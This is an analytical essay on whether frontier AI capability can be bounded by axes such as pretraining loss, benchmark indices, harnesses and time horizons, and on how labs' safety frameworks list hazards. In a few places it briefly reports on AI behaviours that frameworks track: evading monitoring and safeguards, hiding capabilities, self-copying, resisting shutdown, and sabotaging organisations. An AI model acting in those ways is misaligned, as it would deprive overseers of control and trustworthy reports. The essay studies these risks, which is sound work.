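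No formula based only on loss could give GPT-4o an ECI score of 127 and o1 a score of 142.5. Epoch AI's estimates of progress by the best models range from about 14 to 17 ECI points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 amounts to more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 and o3 are stronger evidence against using loss as a single axis, because loss ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan notes that a limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3.

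OpenAI's models show a similar gap over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored far higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. The blog concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Capability growth also sped up almost two years before the fall in loss did, which would be odd if loss determined capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR post, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its capability index to April 2024, when growth nearly doubled,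 around the time reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. The two series cover different sets of models, so the comparison is loose.

Part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the negative log probabilities for a passage add up to 250, a model that splits it into 250 tokens has a loss of 1.00, while an equally good model that splits it into 225 has a loss of 1.11. The change could therefore hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o1, which split text the same way.

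### Could loss still set a ceiling?

Someone who accepts all these figures could still defend Pachocki's idea that later methods harness an intelligence formed in pretraining. Loss would then set the upper limit on what a model could do, and later training would determine how much of that potential it reached. GPT-4o and o3 would have the same limit, but o3 would be closer to it.

A rough count of information makes this plausible. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of pretraining, which is the information needed to pick one token out of tens of thousands. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before receiving it. With so little information from each attempt, reinforcement learning probably relies heavily on what the model learned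 in pretraining. But this count covers only the quantity of information, and one bit about whether a long proof works may be far more useful than one bit about the next word in a web page.

The ceiling also does little to define an envelope unless someone can work out how high it is. In 2023, nobody could have deduced from GPT-4's loss what a model with roughly that loss would do by the end of 2025, and OpenAI found out only by building one. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that further training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. This is a guess that the published losses neither support nor rule out.

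### Nineteen open models

GPT-4o and its successors come from one company, and the change from one to the next may have been exceptional. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, therefore looked for the same effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their pretraining loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for the different ways in which they split text. He then fitted this equation:

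ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so two models with the same loss released a year apart would differ by about seven points. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the progress would have continued at a fixed loss.

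The choice of test text made little difference. This weakens the objection to OpenAI's curve that newer models predict code better merely because developers now emphasize code more in training. Restricting the fit to one company's models changed the estimate more, although 52% stayed within the margins of error.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into other improvements. All 19 models in his sample already reason at length, so the fit can't include the gain from introducing that method. OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to o3 included that gain and added 22 points in about eleven months, more than three times the rate Ivanov found. The fit would also leave out the gain from the next method of similar importance.

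The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models, which appears to support a small envelope. Loss and date together seem to be nearly enough to predict the index, though loss alone leaves out too much. However, date is a proxy for everything developers learned over time, such as better training tasks, reward methods and data. A company that discovers a new method can build a much stronger model without any change in loss or date. Because the equation predicts an overall index, a model could also match the prediction while being unusually good at one dangerous skill.

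Training compute, the number of calculations used in training, has a similar weakness when used as the only measure. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. 凤凰网科技 reports that these included some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI development, but the same amount can now produce a better model.

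### Changing the number but not the model

Ability and loss can each change while the other stays fixed. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

A milder version would be less obvious. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion. If the loss on the other tokens is 0.70, the total loss is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7, or 0.90. A model in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities would then have about the same measured loss as GPT-4o.

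Kaplan likewise argues that a developer could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its real ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that competent auditors could check for this by reading the training code, or by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They expect blatant tricks to be detected, but are less sure about honest changes. For example, if a model is trained to predict several tokens at once, it is no longer clear which number to compare with earlier losses.

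Loss readings can mislead even when no company cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token than equally good OpenAI models would. Each company also tests on its own private code. Several OpenAI employees replied that it isn't hard to adjust for the difference in tokens, and Ivanov's study supports them. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily provide a shared test text. These problems mean that the chart's caption has to specify conditions such as the test text and how it is split into tokens, whereas the gains from later training add axes to the chart.

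### Computing time, tools and the test setup

A model's abilities also depend on how people run it. Raschka describes three stages: pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools and manages its work on a task. People can replace the harness without changing the model.

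The setup can make a large difference to a score. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by the same writer, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. This puts Fable ahead of Astra when both use the standard setup, but behind when Astra uses the adapted one. The second comparison is uneven, because Fable might also do better with a setup designed for it. But the two models are roughly tied on the ECI, and neither that index nor a pretraining loss would have predicted the 30-point gap between Astra's scores on the two setups.

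Forecasters had run into this problem earlier. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted AI agents' scores on three benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They used release date to predict a general score, and the general score to predict each benchmark result. A single forecast per benchmark was not enough, so they made separate ones for agents with little elicitation and for agents whose developers had refined the prompts and tools. For the start of 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering benchmark, of 54% with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. They warned that these figures might be too low, because the method did not account for recent gains from giving models more computing time per task.

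Extra computing time can allow an agent to reason longer or make more attempts, and more attempts raise the chance of succeeding at a dangerous task. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
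|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A tester who made one attempt would probably record a failure, and an attacker who made a hundred would probably succeed. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and real attempts are less so. If the agent lacks a skill that the attack requires, it may fail all hundred times, so the chance of success could rise more slowly with further attempts or stop rising. Testers should report the computing budget with any score on a test of dangerous ability, because the result at one budget is an unreliable guide to the result at a much larger one.

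A model's design can make the effects of loss and computing time harder to separate. draganover discusses looped models, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times before producing a token, and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is one. Looping can further improve what a model does without written reasoning, so even this ability, which loss predicts best, has more than one cause.

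### Do more axes solve the problem?

Adding variables improves the description. Loss alone can't distinguish GPT-4o from o3, but a score measured after all training can, because it reflects both pretraining and later training. Computing time is also a convenient axis because it has units and testers can measure results at several budgets and draw a curve. A general capability score and a computing budget might well predict most of the variation in average performance.

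The setup is harder to turn into an axis because nothing lies halfway between the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 and the one adapted for OpenAI's models. A tester can try several setups, but results for two of them don't indicate what a third, better one would achieve. Later training is also hard to turn into an axis. People can measure the hours or computing power it used, but nobody has a scale for the choice of tasks and rewards, which also matters.

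Kaplan's proposed replacement for loss alone also includes several measures: loss, a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Four measures are still few, but he chose them because they bear on particular risks, and he does not claim that everything else a model can do follows from them.

Aircraft designers can hold many such variables fixed by drawing each V–n diagram for one weight and one flap position. A company that runs its own model can similarly fix the version, the tools and the computing time each user gets, which leaves fewer variables free when testers measure that system. This doesn't work for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further, connect it to new tools and run it for as long as they can pay.

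Ice on a wing illustrates why the list is hard to complete, even for a company with full control. The dimensional analysis that reduces lift to three numbers assumes a fixed wing shape, which ice changes. Later training similarly changes the model whose loss the developer has measured. Engineers can at least grow ice on a wing in a refrigerated wind tunnel and measure how much lift the wing loses. AI developers can test the training methods and tools they already have, but when OpenAI measured GPT-4, no one was charting the effect of reasoning at length, which did the most to weaken the link between loss and ability.

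## Does AI capability have an outer limit?

An envelope needs a closed boundary as well as a short list of axes. Stalling, structural strength and engine thrust limit an aircraft's flight envelope, as does heat from friction and compression, which weakens the skin at very high speeds. Engineers understand each of these limits and can measure where it takes effect. It is harder to say what would limit AI capability, partly because "bounded" has several meanings. It can mean that a test has a top score, that a task has a best possible performance, or that the technology itself will run into a physical or practical limit.

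### Full marks on a test

Benchmark scores often climb steeply and then flatten just below 100%. The flattening comes from the test and isn't evidence that the technology is nearing its limit. Ho and colleagues point out that a very good model and an extremely good one both get full marks, so the test can't distinguish them.

The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) produces this effect. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit every year, and developers give it two invented tests that differ only in difficulty:

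| Year | Capability | Easier test (difficulty 1, slope 4) | Harder test (difficulty 3, slope 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 98% |

Someone who saw only the easier test would conclude that progress stopped after year 2. For this reason, Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page.

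The ECI has no maximum score, and its record reached 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. If that still holds, the recent rate of about 14 points a year means that task length grows about sevenfold each year.

An open-ended scale doesn't mean that capability is unlimited, any more than the Celsius scale means that an oven can reach any temperature. The ECI also works only while some benchmarks are too hard for the best models to get full marks. If a model got full marks on every benchmark, higher and higher estimates of its capability would keep fitting its scores slightly better, so the calculation would not converge on a value.

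Such benchmarks are getting expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says the hundred-thousand-dollar cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024. It also describes a different kind of evidence, in which researchers judged that Claude could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

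Models that score high on tests can also have obvious shortcomings at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The best possible result on a task

Some tasks have a limit that no system can pass. Nobody can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses or predict fair coin flips correctly more than half the time in the long run. In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of a much less obvious limit on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices.

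The ordinary way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers had reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

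In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4. Several mathematicians then found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave a scholarly account of the method. The November paper proved that no method can have a lower exponent. OpenAI also wrote out the proof for the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

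The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how far these networks can be compressed, and repeated use of the algorithm would eventually exceed that limit, so no such algorithm can exist.

For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the exponents give the following counts, leaving out constant factors:

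| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | About 170 billion |
| 2.371 (best known in 2024) | About 3 billion |
| 2.25 (OpenAI, 2026) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the value many expected) | 100 million |

For every matrix size n, the paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million in this example. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this exact figure.

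The limit on the exponent applies only to how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. It doesn't restrict how fast a chip performs each operation, how many chips a company buys or what a model does with the results. Maier notes that the limit makes no difference to practical computing. A system that multiplied matrices as efficiently as possible could still improve at chemistry or persuasion.

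A limit on a task also does not necessarily limit harm. For example, no computer can decipher a message encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused, but an attacker can still steal the key or trick the recipient into revealing the message. Limits rule out a harm only if there is one on every route to it, and each is below the level of ability that the harm requires. A burglar who opens a certain lock every time cannot get better at opening it, but that limit does not keep the burglar out.

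### The floor in scaling laws

Predicting text has a limit too. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file settles which. Pretraining loss therefore can't fall to zero on new material. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models, and a common one gives this floor its own term:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. If a is 0.3, a developer needs a model about ten times larger to halve A/N^a, so each further reduction of the same size requires adding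 more parameters than the last.

Nobody can train an infinite model to observe E, so researchers have to estimate it by extending a curve. Quite different floors can fit the same data. The two invented laws below combine parameters and text into a single measure of scale. After k tenfold increases, the first gives a loss of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80^k and the second gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.74^k.

| Scale | Loss with a floor of 0.50 | Loss with a floor of 0.60 |
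|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The laws agree to two decimal places over a thousandfold range, so a developer who had trained models only in that range could not tell which floor was right.

The floor also depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens. A fitted law describes one way of building and training models, so a new method can change its constants.

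OpenAI's published losses show that extending a curve is risky. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, but it takes about one year at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for the months since February 2026. Raschka reads the figures as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

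The loss can't keep falling at its recent pace. At that pace, it would go from 0.76 to zero in about five years, and zero loss is impossible for code that contains any arbitrary choices. The published losses are not enough to predict when the decline will slow.

Even a model whose average loss is close to the floor could have a lot left to learn, because rare tokens barely affect the average. Suppose a model matches an ideal predictor except on one token in 500, where it gives the right answer less than a hundredth of the probability that the ideal predictor would. These tokens add only about 0.01 to the average loss, but they might include the decisive steps in proofs.

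Training after pretraining can also take a model beyond the abilities shown in its training text. A model that perfectly predicted amateur chess games would reproduce the amateurs' mistakes, but rewarding it for winning can teach it to avoid them. Capability can rise a lot at about the same pretraining loss, as it did from GPT-4o to o3.

### What could stop the technology?

Physics limits every computer through energy, heat and the speed of signals, but these limits are probably far away. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level ability on very little power. Data centres use millions of times more power than that.

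Practical limits are closer. Developers could run short of chips, electricity, money, useful training text or time for experiments. These resources limit AI capability much as engine thrust limits an aircraft's performance. But an engine's maximum thrust is known when the aircraft enters service, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

METR looked for signs of such limits in a November 2026 study of research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. It observed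 no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

This is good evidence that Anthropic is not already being slowed by a limit. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, since it covers one company, and Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted. A wing's lift also rises almost in a straight line until shortly before the stall. Engineers know where the stall is because they have tested wings past it in wind tunnels, but nobody has run an equivalent test on AI.

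### Does a single model have an edge?

A V–n diagram describes one aircraft and doesn't predict the future of aviation. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's limits, whatever its successors might do.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to locate such a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks, six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is:

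P(success) = σ(s × log₂(H / t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, s is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function as in the ECI. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. H measures the difficulty of the tasks. When the AI completes a task, it usually needs much less time than a person.

For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

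| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, over a range in which the longest task is 256 times as long as the shortest. The model does not go abruptly from reliable to incapable at any length, unlike a wing, which goes from lifting to stalling within a few degrees of angle of attack.

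Success can divide more sharply between individual tasks. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Part of the gradual slope therefore comes from averaging over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and task length alone doesn't distinguish them.

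Six runs can't fully establish that an agent always or never succeeds at a task. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each run has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of failing all six, and testers may then list the task as one it can't do.

An envelope for reliable use would need to show the length of task at which a model almost never fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For the invented model, the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure depends entirely on whether the curve has the right shape near 99% success.

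Horizons also differ by kind of work. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks are cleaner than most real work because a program can score them.

### Longer tasks and less certain measurements

For the strongest models, even the 50% point is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that few remained to show where it began to fail, and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were only estimates. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

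The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so researchers know how fast the limit is moving much more precisely than they know where it is.

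In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on a report by The Information, reports that by November leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's 20 November update, which introduced the open-ended tasks, also added much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make failures visible again, but METR has had to estimate how long some of them would take people. On open-ended tasks, it also needs people to judge the results.

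Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon will reach about four working weeks by mid-2027, and timing two people on one task of that length will take eight weeks of skilled labour.

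## Do dangerous abilities follow general ability?

A time horizon of four working weeks does not distinguish between writing an accounting system and planning an attack on a power grid, so AI companies and regulators also keep lists of particular hazards. An envelope could use one axis for all of these hazards if they all rose with general ability. If they move separately, each needs its own axis, and someone has to know which hazards to include.

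### The hazards on the lists

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

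The third threshold is for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them. Whether a system crosses it depends on how heavily people rely on the system, what it has access to, and its capacity for subterfuge. The same model could therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company but not in a school.

The fourth is for automated research, and for now Anthropic tests only research on AI itself. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also cross it, if the doubling was plausibly due to automation and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into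 one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI's contribution, is close to this threshold, although the two baselines may differ.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has research categories for less well understood dangers. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include a model's ability to hide its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down.

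Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) both add a category for harmful manipulation and extend the weapons category to radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
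| Cyber attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate hazard |
| AI acting against human control | Yes | Research category | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The same company can use different lists of risks for different purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but in a proposal for regulation, the company includes offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks to prioritise.

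The missing cyber threshold is especially surprising because hacking ability led to one of Anthropic's most cautious releases. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber attacks are still not among the core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

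### How a hazard gets onto a list

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring the danger to be measurable makes sense for a list that triggers safeguards, because a company can't act on a threshold it can't test. But it also means a severe danger can stay off the list because nobody has built a good test for it.

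Anthropic gives more weight to expected damage, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that AI must have a clear role in the danger, beyond what other technologies already make possible. The company gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or caused little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers how hard it would be to get early warning and respond in time.

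Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of causing 10 million deaths and another has a 20% chance of causing 10,000. Their expected damages are 100,000 and 2,000 deaths, so the first hazard gets priority even though it is much less likely. This ranking is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, which nobody can check against past cases if the attack has never happened.

Anthropic deliberately keeps the list short. It argues that studying a few risks closely will produce better safeguards than studying many less thoroughly, and that some of those safeguards will also help with other dangers. Under the EU code, by contrast, companies must always assess four named risks and also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

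### Rising together

There are good reasons to expect dangerous abilities to follow general ability. Planning an attack requires reading technical papers, writing programs and correcting mistakes, as does ordinary research. In the four-axis extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), tests of weapons-related knowledge fall on the same axis as tests of science.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the question, compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score. One benchmark was a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Models with higher general capability tended to answer more of its questions correctly.

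Much more evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested over 30 leading systems. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
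| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts with PhDs (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |

The biology questions are difficult even for experts, who scored 38%, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%. In cybersecurity, a model could for the first time complete some tasks in 2025 that usually require more than ten years of experience. The 50% time horizon for cyber tasks doubled roughly every eight months.

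The institute also tested how much AI helps people. Participants without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, using either leading models or the internet alone. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean 54% of the AI group did. Feasible instructions are far from a finished experiment, but this result is stronger evidence of danger than a quiz score because it measures what a person gains from the model.

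These trends have the same weakness as the correlations between benchmarks, because hacking and biology abilities could rise together simply as newer models replace older ones. Comparing models released around the same time is a better test.

One such comparison is between open and closed models. The institute reports that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If hacking depended on a separate ability, the gap in cybersecurity could easily be a few weeks or several years. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The general and cyber estimates come from different years, so the match is only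 rough, but we would expect it if hacking mostly follows general ability.

The strongest closed models fit this pattern too. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the general ECI with a score of 169, and both scored 171 on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that tests of the model showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out cyber ability at its highest risk level, "critical".

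### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber index

Claude Mythos Preview is the most closely studied case of a possible departure from the trend. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. These are separate skills, because someone may notice that a program mishandles certain inputs without being able to use the mistake to take control of the computer.

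Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, using a version of the ECI method. Some benchmarks needed correction first. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% can be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as full marks, so a model that exploited 40% of the flaws would score 40 / 65, or 62%. Without this correction, a model that exploited almost every exploitable flaw would still seem to have a lot of room to improve.

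On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some observers had seen no difference between the two models because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

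Twenty-one organisations disclosed far more serious flaws than in 2025, with increases of 142% over the baseline in April and 262% in May. Some of this rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free model use for the work. Testers who find ten flaws by running a tool for 100 hours might find thirty by running the same tool on other programs for 300 hours.

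Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

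Later figures do not settle the question. Epoch AI (2026) attributes part of a continued rise in disclosures to flaws becoming easier to find, but thinks greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed. The totals also exclude flaws that people have found but not yet disclosed.

The cyber trend line plots scores against time, so a model that was unusually strong at everything would also be above it. Being seven months ahead of that trend therefore doesn't show that a model's hacking ability is ahead of its general ability. Mowshowitz describes the jump in overall ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as big enough to span several releases. Hacking ability may have risen in step with other abilities, but faster than the earlier trend over time.

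The contrast between the two skills is better evidence that they move separately. Exploitation clearly jumped, while discovery may have improved much less, and a single cybersecurity axis would average the two changes. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a similar difference. The model continued to improve on short puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, but it made a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that it completed one of these simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it at all.

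The skills also affect each other. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could write a working exploit, which proves that a suspected flaw is real. Progress in writing exploits therefore made its ability to find flaws more useful, even if it found few that earlier models would have missed.

Automated research is a clearer case of a dangerous ability not rising in step with general ability. Anthropic's August report includes an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, it is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

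| Model | Score for replacing researchers |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

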